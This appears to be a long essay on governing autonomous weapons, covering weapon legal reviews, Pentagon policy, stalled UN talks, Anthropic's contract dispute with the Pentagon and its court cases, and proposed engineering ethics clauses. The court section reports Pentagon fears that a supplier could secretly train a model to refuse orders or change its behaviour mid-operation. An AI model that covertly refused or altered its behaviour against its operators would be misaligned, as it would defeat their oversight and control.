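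| Courts | Whether officials kept within the law | A lawsuit by someone the officials harmed | Decide whether a weapon is wise or right |
| A supplier | What customers may do with its product | Contract terms, or a refusal to sell | Stop a customer from going to a rival |

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires countries that have joined the protocol to determine, when they study, develop, buy or adopt a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers check whether a treaty bans that type of weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects as the law requires. They consider the weapon's expected use and need not foresee every misuse.

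On setting A, nearly all the hypothetical seeker's flags were right on a road with heavy military traffic, but fewer than half were right on a road with little. A lawyer could reasonably approve the drone for the first road, reject it for the second and write that condition into the army's instructions. A review can therefore restrict how an army uses a weapon without banning it. The lawyer needs to review the drone again if the makers retrain the seeker.

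The procedure has weaknesses. Each country reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and no outside body checks the result. Only a minority of the countries bound by Article 36 are known to have a regular procedure. The United States never ratified the protocol, though the Pentagon's own rules require a legal review of new weapons. Reviewers also apply existing law, and no treaty in force bans machines from selecting people to kill, so the reviews offer little help to those who believe machines should never do so.

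### The American phrase about human judgment

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons, also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target, although people often think it does one or the other. American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. An officer may exercise judgement by sending a weapon into a particular area for an hour and letting it find its own targets there.

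A single rule for every weapon would work badly, since a person cannot approve each shot of a gun that defends a ship against missiles. But a standard as flexible as "appropriate" rules out very few arrangements for human control, and an engineer can't use it to determine whether five seconds of review per target is enough.

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, keeping the phrase and adding a requirement to follow the department's principles for ethical AI. That version was apparently still in force in July 2026, when Tan argued for changing its definitions. The directive is the department's own policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. European legislators have also left military AI largely unregulated. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the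 European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely.

### How the UN talks lost the word "negotiate"

A treaty could forbid what existing law allows. Since 2014 diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention has separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

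Nations met in Geneva in November 2026 for a week-long review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The conference ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

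*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the drafting almost hour by hour. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his verdict on the result is partisan, but his chronology is informative. A clear majority first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, delegates had marked all the operative parts as disputed by putting them in square brackets. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still provided for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three. According to talk among delegates, the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

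The change of verb probably matters less than it seems. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, at Russia's urging, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee had produced one by the end of 2024. The more serious loss is that states have not agreed what the "instrument" will be. It could be a binding protocol or a list of good practices, and Russia or the United States can block a protocol.

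Supporters of a treaty mostly argue that it is urgent. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Armies will also be less willing to give up weapons once they have bought thousands and trained with them. Supporters also want a person to be held responsible for each killing. Some, like the UN Secretary-General, object to machines targeting people however well the machines work.

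ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop the weapons. Opponents of a treaty have also argued on principle that the law of war already covers every weapon, that nobody can define autonomy well enough to ban it, and that more precise weapons may spare civilians, as Arkin hopes. The first argument appeared in Geneva in draft wording that would have the new text mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law.

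That argument does not address the objection that existing law permits too much. Definitions are a more serious problem, because the same weapon can be supervised or autonomous depending on the mode its crew selects, but a treaty could restrict modes of use instead of types of weapon. Verification may be the hardest part, because although inspectors can count missiles, a software update could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one overnight without any visible change. Engineers could help determine how well inspectors could detect such an update, but whether a country should accept a ban that its enemies could secretly break is a political judgement.

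Løvold concludes that serious supporters will have to look outside the convention. Opponents of anti-personnel mines did so in 1997, and most countries joined their treaty. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and since 2025 five countries that border Russia have left. A treaty among willing states can make a weapon much rarer, but it has the least effect on countries that think they need the weapon.

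### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

With no treaty and a flexible directive, some of the most definite limits on American military AI were clauses in a commercial contract with Anthropic. The company makes Claude, a general-purpose AI model that can answer questions and carry out tasks with little supervision. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

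In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts about Anthropic's terms for the military. The terms were fairly permissive and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them because it could not see what military users asked Claude to do, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

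In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until five o'clock on the 27th to agree. If it did not, he said, he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without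 restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Fortune (2026) reported a company statement that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either restriction. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

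The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote "we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

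Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and said the company had wanted "an approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports identified that operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

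Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that anyone had tried to stop it. The Pentagon has a better argument about the telephone call. An officer with minutes to act could reasonably object to a contract that requires him to call a company first, even if the company would probably say yes.

### Why two courts reached different results

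Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March because Congress lets only the Washington appeals court hear challenges under one of the statutes. Lin ruled on 27 August, and the appeals court ruled 2–1 on 25 September.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
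| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | The same kinds of act, but also "manipulate" a product |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The difference between the laws explains much of the result. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. He wrote that the definition in the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company shapes how Claude behaves by training it, and the majority thought this could count as manipulation even with noble intentions.

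Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

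The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over a model in use. Lin found that it has none after delivery, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new version before approving it. Katsas replied that the Pentagon will need new versions, because it can't use systems "trapped in amber", and Anthropic will train those too. Neither side offered a test result that settled the engineering question of whether tests would catch a version trained to refuse certain orders. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

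If models are that hard to predict, the problem affects every supplier. Lin noted that the government had conceded this, leaving only its distrust of Anthropic in particular. Such unpredictability would also support Anthropic's case for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon feared that the model would refuse to act when needed, Anthropic feared that it would attack the wrong people, and both fears depend on nobody being sure what it will do.

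The courts contradict each other on free speech, and both relied on timing. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. He wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual", as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. But that statement was both the final refusal and the public criticism, so the dates can't show which provoked the Pentagon. Lin's better evidence is Michael's memo, which lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk had risen.

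Neither court ruled on whether autonomous weapons are acceptable or whether Claude is good enough to control one. The Washington judges were reluctant even to manage the Pentagon's purchases. In April they refused to suspend the designation, after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

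On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample for that prediction. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's order blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company.

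### If the AI becomes reliable

Anthropic refused two uses for largely different reasons, which the agreed-facts test separates. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly on performance grounds. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake might do. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) began by stressing the importance of using AI to defend democracies. He added that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that the company had offered to help make AI reliable enough for them.

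If trials showed that Claude made very few mistakes, this objection would no longer apply, and Anthropic would need another reason to keep the restriction. But Amodei's statement includes no figure for how few mistakes would be acceptable, so the Pentagon can fairly complain that it cannot meet a standard its supplier has not specified.

The company may have a second objection to the weapons. In an essay in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on autonomous weapons as well as surveillance, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Better technology does not remove that danger, because more reliable weapons are also more useful to a tyrant.

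Anthropic opposes mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The worry is that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless facts into a detailed picture of someone's life, and can do so for millions of people at once. Amodei told the Pentagon that existing law was not written with this in mind. In a court brief supporting the company, the civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) likewise argue that current law does too little to protect people when agencies apply AI to the vast datasets they already hold.

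Greater accuracy strengthens the objection to mass surveillance, because a program that is always right about whom you met last week intrudes more than one that is often wrong. It would remove only a small part of the objection, Anthropic's warning that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A new privacy law could close the legal gap, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks mass surveillance violates rights whatever the law allows.

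Anthropic could therefore agree to power autonomous weapons in a few years and still refuse the surveillance without contradicting itself. Employees who backed the company because they believe no machine should ever choose to kill hold a view it has not adopted.

### Whether a supplier may set conditions

Hegseth's announcement included an argument about democracy. The president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, he wrote, "not unelected tech executives". Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

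1. Citizens elect a government to defend them, and can remove it if it does so badly or wrongly.
2. Nobody elects a company's managers, and voters cannot remove them.
3. A supplier that sets conditions on the use of force takes part of the decision away from the government.
4. So a supplier should allow every use that the law allows.

The Washington majority took a similar view of authority. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic accepts the first step of this argument.

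The third step is true only in some circumstances. A government can still get what one company refuses to sell, unless nobody else sells it or the army has come to depend on that company's product. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. The Pentagon did depend on Claude for a while, because contractors had built the model into their products and removing it took months. Constantin reports that by September, 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal, like Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, had far less effect on what the military could do than on what the company supplied.

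The fourth step depends on what "lawful" covers. Many of the specific American rules on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy, so a contract that allows all lawful uses largely lets the Pentagon set its own limits. The democratic argument is much stronger for a law debated in Congress than for a contract term drafted by an under secretary.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said in late February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the uses that Anthropic had refused. If that was true, the restrictions would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do, and the dispute was mostly about who had the authority to impose them. The Pentagon could still argue against the restrictions on the grounds that it does not know what the next war will require, and Anthropic could argue that it needed them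 in a contract because a spokesman's denial is not binding.

The argument for letting suppliers set limits starts from the ordinary freedom to decline work. An engineer may refuse to build a weapon she thinks is wrong or unsafe, and it would be odd for her to lose that freedom by founding a company. Former national security officials made a related argument in a brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law. They said the government may buy a different product but may not punish a company for its conscientious beliefs.

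Suppliers' freedom to set conditions also carries risks. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so if they all adopted the same restriction, their managers would in effect have made national policy. The right to set conditions can't depend on whether the conditions are good, so it would also cover a supplier whose terms would be hateful to people who like Anthropic's, such as one that forbade an army to use its software in defence of a particular ally.

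A legislature has better remedies for both problems. It can ban a use it thinks wrong, which binds every supplier, or openly compel companies to supply something the country cannot do without. Without new legislation, a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can still use another supplier, and Lin and the former officials agree that the Pentagon was free to do so. The disagreement is about the penalty. The majority in Washington thought a clean break sensible because contractors might use Claude in countless ways that nobody had time to examine. But the label also marked Anthropic as a security risk in front of its other customers. Over a hundred of them contacted the company with fears and doubts, and it estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Other suppliers may accept terms they think unsafe to avoid a similar penalty.

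### Where the engineering profession was

These events support the claim that the decision lies outside the engineering profession, at least as a description of who holds power. Diplomats weakened the treaty text, a cabinet secretary set the contract terms, and judges decided how far he could go. The Washington court's docket lists briefs from former judges, retired military leaders, trade associations, civil-liberties groups and Catholic theologians, but no engineering society appears on it. In October the theologians and former CIA director Leon Panetta also supported a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

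That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show that the societies had nothing to contribute. Much of the case was about engineering. Amodei based the weapons restriction on what Anthropic knew of how its models fail, and the Pentagon's fear of sabotage was justified only if a supplier could secretly change a model's behaviour. Employees of OpenAI and Google did file a brief, but in their personal capacities. A society of engineers could have explained what testing can reveal about a model without taking a position on the war.

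The profession also has a direct interest in the outcome, because most engineering codes require members to report dangers to the client, and sometimes to others. In San Francisco, 38 people who work on AI told Lin that the government's measures would chill "professional debate" among those who best understand how the technology could go wrong. The Washington majority held that Anthropic's public warnings were protected speech, and that the Pentagon had acted only on the refused contract term. But Anthropic gave its warning and its refusal in the same statement, as an engineer would when telling a customer that a drone was not ready and declining to sign it off. Engineers will need more courage to give such warnings if a government may punish the refusals that come with them.

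## Whether a code could cover autonomous weapons

In 2015 Les Chambers wanted a code of ethics to forbid engineers to develop autonomous weapons. The codes that British and American engineers are most likely to consult still contain no such rule. Some people think none ever could, because a professional code is the wrong kind of document for deciding what a country may build. One way to test this stronger claim is to write the missing rule and see where it fails. A ban might read:

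> Members shall not knowingly help to design a weapon that selects people and attacks them without further human action.

A less ambitious clause would leave the decision with officials but make sure they know they are taking it:

> If a design choice affects who is likely to be harmed, who can stop an attack or who can be held accountable for it, members shall report the choice, the alternatives and the test results to an official with authority over the weapon.

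A workable clause has to cover the right weapons, win the support of enough members and carry some consequence for those who break it. It also has to be worth having even if engineers in other countries ignore it.

### A ban on weapons that select people

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft on the ethics of AI, was published for public comment. Its chapter on weapons, written by volunteers, argued that professional codes had "significant loopholes" because they govern how members behave but seldom what members make. It recommended that every code cover a member's choice to work on technology "deemed threatening to humanity", but did not specify who would decide which technologies met that description. The chapter called it unethical to design autonomous weapons for use against people. It accepted weapons in which a person controls the critical functions, and autonomous weapons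 that defend against objects such as incoming missiles.

If the Ukrainian investigators are right, the ban's wording would not have covered the Molniya drones that hit Zaporizhzhia, because their software was looking for objects rather than people. *Targeting people* (2019), by the campaign group Article 36, argues for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people but stresses that this would not be enough. Yet a clause covering every autonomous weapon that might kill someone would probably also prohibit the guns that protect ships from missiles, which few people want to ban.

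Another difficulty is that circumstances can change after an operator approves an attack. A drone might strike four minutes later, when the targeted man is carrying a child. The IEEE volunteers asked how long an approval should last and proposed a workshop on the question. Software can change too. An engineer who trains a seeker to find trucks has obeyed the ban, even if a colleague retrains it the next week to find people. The draft proposed building the human-approval hardware into parts the weapon needs to operate, so that nobody could easily remove it.

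Careful drafting could probably deal with most of this, but agreement among members is harder to get. Most of the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons, so a ban might win a vote in some professional societies. But many members of an engineering society earn their living from defence. *Including Questions of Military and Defense Technology in Engineering Ethics Education* (Papadopoulos and Hable, 2008) estimated that defence made up 8.8 percent of American engineering work in 2006, compared with 2.8 percent of all work. For aerospace engineers the figure was 20.3 percent. Most of these people were not building autonomous weapons and could have supported a ban without risking their jobs. Still, a rule that a third of the members thought mistaken would have much less authority over them than a rule against bribery.

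A society could expel a member who broke the ban, but *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) points out that leaving IEEE or ACM does not stop anyone from practising. The society would also rarely hear about a breach, since much of the work is secret. American societies would need legal advice, because the Supreme Court has struck down one professional rule as a restraint on competition. It is uncertain how a court would treat an agreement to refuse a whole class of work.

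IEEE had over 400,000 members in more than 160 countries in 2016, so its code applies across borders, unlike a national law. But a government can hire engineers who never joined. If Ukrainian engineers obeyed the ban and Russian engineers did not, the country under attack would give up a weapon that the attacker kept. Supporters can reply that some acts are wrong whatever the enemy does, as most people believe about torture. That is a good reply if the objection is that it is degrading for a machine to choose whom to kill, but a weaker one if the worry is that these weapons make wars more likely, because a ban that only one side obeys may not prevent any wars.

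### What became of the IEEE draft

The full edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, omitted the chapter on weapons. The acknowledgements thanked the weapons committee, by then under Peter Asaro, and explained that its chapter was missing "for timing reasons" but might appear in a later publication once IEEE had reviewed and accepted it. Two other chapters were left out for the same stated reason, so the omission may not have been due to a quarrel, although Asaro is a leading opponent of autonomous weapons and many IEEE members work in defence. The edition also carried a disclaimer that its contents were not necessarily IEEE policy. When IEEE revised its code of ethics in 2020, it added nothing about weapons.

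The work continued in a different form when an independent group under IEEE's standards association produced a document on the ethical and technical challenges of autonomous weapons in 2021. IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), a white paper on military AI, is meant to help people identify the technical considerations that bear on legal requirements, ethical discussion and responsibility, from a system's design to its use. It could be very useful to an engineer handing a choice back to an official, but it falls far short of calling the engineer's work unethical. IEEE lists no standards or active projects from the working group behind the paper.

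### What doctors and chemists could rely on

A professional code can forbid work that a state has lawfully ordered, as medical codes do. The American Medical Association's code bars doctors from taking part in executions, and the World Medical Association's Declaration of Tokyo has barred them from taking part in torture since 1975. The rule on executions covers only what doctors do with their skills, so each doctor remains free to support the death penalty. An engineering code could likewise forbid members from building a weapon without ruling on whether the country may have it.

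The parallel with doctors is incomplete, though, because states executed people for centuries without them and could do so again, whereas no state can build a drone without engineers. If every engineer obeyed a ban, the profession would in effect be deciding for the voters, and if only some obeyed, the others would build the weapon anyway.

Doctors and chemists also had support for their rules that engineers mostly lack.

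| Support for a rule | Medicine | Chemistry | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared aim that the work would betray | Healing the patient | Only the general aim of benefiting humanity | Making safe and useful things, which many engineers think includes weapons |
| A licence that a board can withdraw | Yes, within limits set by law | Usually not | Only for the minority of American engineers who need one |
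| A treaty that already bans the work | For torture, not for executions | Yes, for chemical weapons | No |

Mittelstadt describes doctors as having a common goal, the health of the patient, which has shaped their standards over centuries. Killing a healthy prisoner with a doctor's drugs plainly conflicts with that goal. Engineering has no comparable history of keeping away from weapons. Papadopoulos and Hable cite a historian's observation that the term "civil engineer" appeared in the eighteenth century for people who built things other than fortifications or weapons. The first American institution to grant engineering degrees was the military academy at West Point.

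Licensing helps a profession enforce its code, but the law can override the code. In 2007 North Carolina's medical board announced that it might discipline doctors who took an active part in executions. Two years later the state's Supreme Court ruled that the board could not do so, because state law required a doctor to be present. A caring profession can also yield to pressure. In 2005 the American Psychological Association accepted that its members could assist in national security interrogations. Ten years later an outside review found that its officials had worked with the Pentagon to keep the rules loose, and the association banned the work. Engineering societies have far more members in defence, so they should expect at least as much pressure.

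The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans the development, production and use of chemical weapons. In 2015 chemists from more than twenty countries drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines with the support of the organisation that oversees the treaty. The guidelines set out elements for chemists' own codes, covering matters such as education, safety, oversight and the duty to prevent misuse. They carry no penalties. Because states had already agreed that nobody should have chemical weapons, the chemists could concentrate on how to avoid helping anyone to make them.

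An engineering code could conceivably rule out a weapon. A profession doesn't always need a treaty first. Doctors adopted the Declaration of Tokyo against torture nine years before the UN's Convention against Torture, although the Geneva Conventions already banned torture in war. But engineering currently lacks most of the conditions that made such rules possible in other professions. Of these, a treaty is probably the easiest to obtain. If states agreed to ban weapons that select people, an engineering society could adopt the first clause much as chemists adopted their guidelines, and members who objected would be disagreeing with the law as well as with their colleagues. The UN talks have not yet produced such a ban.

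### A duty to disclose value choices

The second clause requires much less agreement among members. Engineers who disagree about whether a drone should exist can still agree that the official buying it should know it will attack about as many civilian vehicles as military ones. Existing codes require honest and complete reports. The clause adds a requirement to report the alternatives, so that the official learns about setting B as well as setting A's error rate.

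The clause's scope is manageable if engineers apply it sensibly. But some choices will be borderline, and a nervous engineer might report everything and overwhelm the official with reports. The clause would work better if the people running a programme agreed at the start which kinds of choice to report.

Secrecy is also less of an obstacle than for a ban, because the report goes to someone inside the programme. A society would still struggle to punish members who stayed silent. But a report leaves a record, and a defence department can require one in its contracts and withhold payment if it isn't made, which is a much stronger penalty than expulsion from a society. The clause also needs a fallback in case a manager refuses to pass the report on. NSPE's rule for when someone overrules an engineer about a danger to life would be a reasonable model.

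The clause would also be worth having even if no other country adopted it. An army that understands its weapons is not weaker for it against an enemy that doesn't, though the paperwork may delay it by a few days. The clause's main weakness is that an official can read an accurate report and approve the weapon anyway. Anyone who thinks a machine should never select a person to kill will also object that the clause only makes people more careful about doing something they shouldn't do at all.

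### Why principles alone change little

Mittelstadt was writing about AI in general when he explained why a good document may have no effect. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many resembling the principles of medical ethics. He argued that they would be less successful than medicine's for four reasons:

- AI developers have no common aim like the patient's health, and no legal duty to put users first. Their companies' interests often conflict with those of the people affected.
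- They have no long professional history to show what a good developer does.
- They have no tested methods for turning principles into practice. "Fairness" and "dignity" attract agreement because people can interpret them differently, and the disagreement returns when someone has to write a requirement.
- They face few penalties from the law or their profession.

Some research supported him. One study found that the ACM code had little effect on the decisions of software professionals and students. A review that pooled many studies found that merely having a code made no detectable difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

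Parts of Mittelstadt's argument are out of date. The European Union has since passed an AI Act, though it excludes defence. He also thought IEEE and ACM could only punish members by expelling them, but both have milder penalties. Other events have supported his argument. He saw "some cause for hope" in the protests at Google, but the company later dropped its pledge not to build weapons.

*Taming the Killer Robot*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, defends lists of principles against the charge that they are a waste of effort. It proposes eleven principles for engineers to build into military AI and criticises the idea of a ban. Principles may well help an engineer who wants guidance, but that doesn't answer Mittelstadt's point about engineers or companies that would prefer to ignore them.

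Mittelstadt's reasons do not apply equally to the two sample clauses. The ban is specific enough to avoid vague wording, but the lack of a common aim and of penalties would badly weaken it. The disclosure clause needs less agreement and produces a document that someone can check. Research on codes suggests that this clause would do the most good where an employer or customer insisted on it. Mittelstadt wanted governments to consider licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with systems built for the public sector. Licensing people who write targeting software would add a real penalty to either clause, but it would also give the government that buys the weapons a large say in who may build them.

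### Rules for the people who use the weapon

In *Towards an Armed Drone Code of Ethics* (2023), Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, wrote a code for a different group, the states that use armed drones and the operators who fly them. He does not regard the aircraft as bad in themselves, so his rules concern how people use them.

| Principle | What it requires | Where it applies |
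|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | Use drones only in armed conflict or law enforcement | Everywhere |
| Human agency | Keep the selection and attack of targets under meaningful human control | Everywhere |
| Operator discretion | Let an operator reasonably refuse to take part in an authorised strike | Everywhere |
| Urgent other-defence | Strike only to protect people facing an immediate threat of death or serious injury | Everywhere |
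| High transparency | Publish where, why and how drones are used, and with what effects, as far as security allows | Everywhere |
| Combined arms | Deploy drones only alongside soldiers, crewed ships or crewed aircraft | War |
| Equal assessor | Use a drone only if its operator can judge a threat as well as an officer on the scene | Policing |
| Graduated response | Use a lethal weapon only if milder measures have failed or would fail | Policing |

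Unlike the engineering codes, this code deals directly with when to kill. Combined arms is meant to stop governments from going to war too easily by keeping some of their own people at risk. Strawser, who thinks states must spare their soldiers unnecessary danger, would object. Operator discretion gives drone pilots a right to refuse that most weapons engineers do not have. Enemark supports this right because pilots see on camera the person who is about to die, and killing that person may do them lasting moral harm.

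Urgent other-defence would be the hardest principle for an army to accept. It allows a strike on a tank that is firing at a village, but apparently not on an ammunition depot a hundred kilometres behind the front. *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones*, a later version, reduces the list to five principles and is still more restrictive than the law.

*A code of ethics for drone users* (Enemark, 2023) argues that a code is quicker to produce than a treaty, that individuals as well as states can adopt it, and that it can encourage new law later. Speed matters because 53 states agreed in 2016 that armed drones should be "used responsibly" and have hardly begun to say what that means. Enemark accepts that a code binds nobody. But a commander who follows one can change what happens in a strike, which an engineering society cannot do.

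Enemark's definition covers only aircraft that their users can recover and use again. This excludes the weapons at the centre of the present dispute, which are drones that crash into their targets, such as the Harpy and the Molniya. A government could adopt all eight principles and keep buying these drones. The code also depends on engineers, because human agency requires a person to be indispensable to the attack "as a matter of system design", and an operator can't add that to a drone built without it.

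### What the profession can do together

Both sample clauses govern the conduct of individual engineers. Joseph Herkert, who taught engineering ethics at North Carolina State University, calls this microethics, which also includes engineers' dealings with clients, employers and one another. He contrasts it with macroethics, which covers the profession's collective responsibility and society's decisions about technology. Under macroethics, a society that cannot agree on a rule about weapons may still have duties concerning them.

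An engineering society can speak in public about what engineers know. The ethics committee of IEEE's robotics society did so in an article on lethal autonomous weapons, in which Righetti and others (2018) tried to separate "hype from reality" for their colleagues. A society could give the same kind of evidence to a court or a parliament. Legislators considering a treaty, for example, need to know whether inspectors could detect a forbidden software update. The society should report where its members agree and admit where they don't, because a statement that hides a split over values will lose credibility as soon as someone challenges it.

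Standards may be the most effective of these tools. The IEEE volunteers complained in 2016 that no standards existed for verifying autonomous weapons, and wanted a full set of tests. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2026) released a defence standard in February, but it covers systems engineering on defence programmes in general. A more useful standard would set out how to measure the share of false alarms that a human reviewer catches when tired and short of time. It need not specify an acceptable share. A buyer could write the test into a contract, and it would then bind even engineers who belong to no professional society.

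Campaigners may object that standards make these weapons respectable, and the 2016 draft warned that legitimising their development would set dangerous precedents. That is a real danger if a professional society offers standards instead of an honest account of its members' moral objections. But armies are already fielding the weapons, and testing them poorly would not make them easier to ban.

### What engineering students learn about weapons

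Engineers can hardly discuss weapons well if they never studied the subject. Papadopoulos and Hable searched 17 engineering ethics textbooks, published between 1964 and 2006, for material on military work. Only seven, including one edited by Herkert, covered it in any substance. Of the six textbooks published since 2000, three did. They also checked 462 cases and essays on a leading ethics website and found five on military or defence topics, compared with 43 on research with human subjects.

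Papadopoulos and Hable used the textbooks available to them locally, and textbooks have changed since 2008, so their numbers are a weak guide to what is on sale now. The numbers are better evidence of how engineers now in senior posts were taught. Papadopoulos and Hable also estimated that about half of federally funded engineering research in the United States was related to defence, assuming that a third of the research at the energy department and NASA was. Many students were therefore likely to encounter defence work in a laboratory before they encountered it in an ethics class.

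Ethics teaching for engineers was still uneven in 2026. Sukel's *How to Become an Ethical Engineer* describes two roommates at Auburn University. The mechanical engineering student had to take an ethics course, but the aerospace student, who might end up working on missiles, did not. The head of the aerospace department replied that other classes already covered ethics. American accreditation rules require universities to teach ethics but don't specify how. Qin Zhu of Virginia Tech told Sukel that many problems in technical courses are purely technical.

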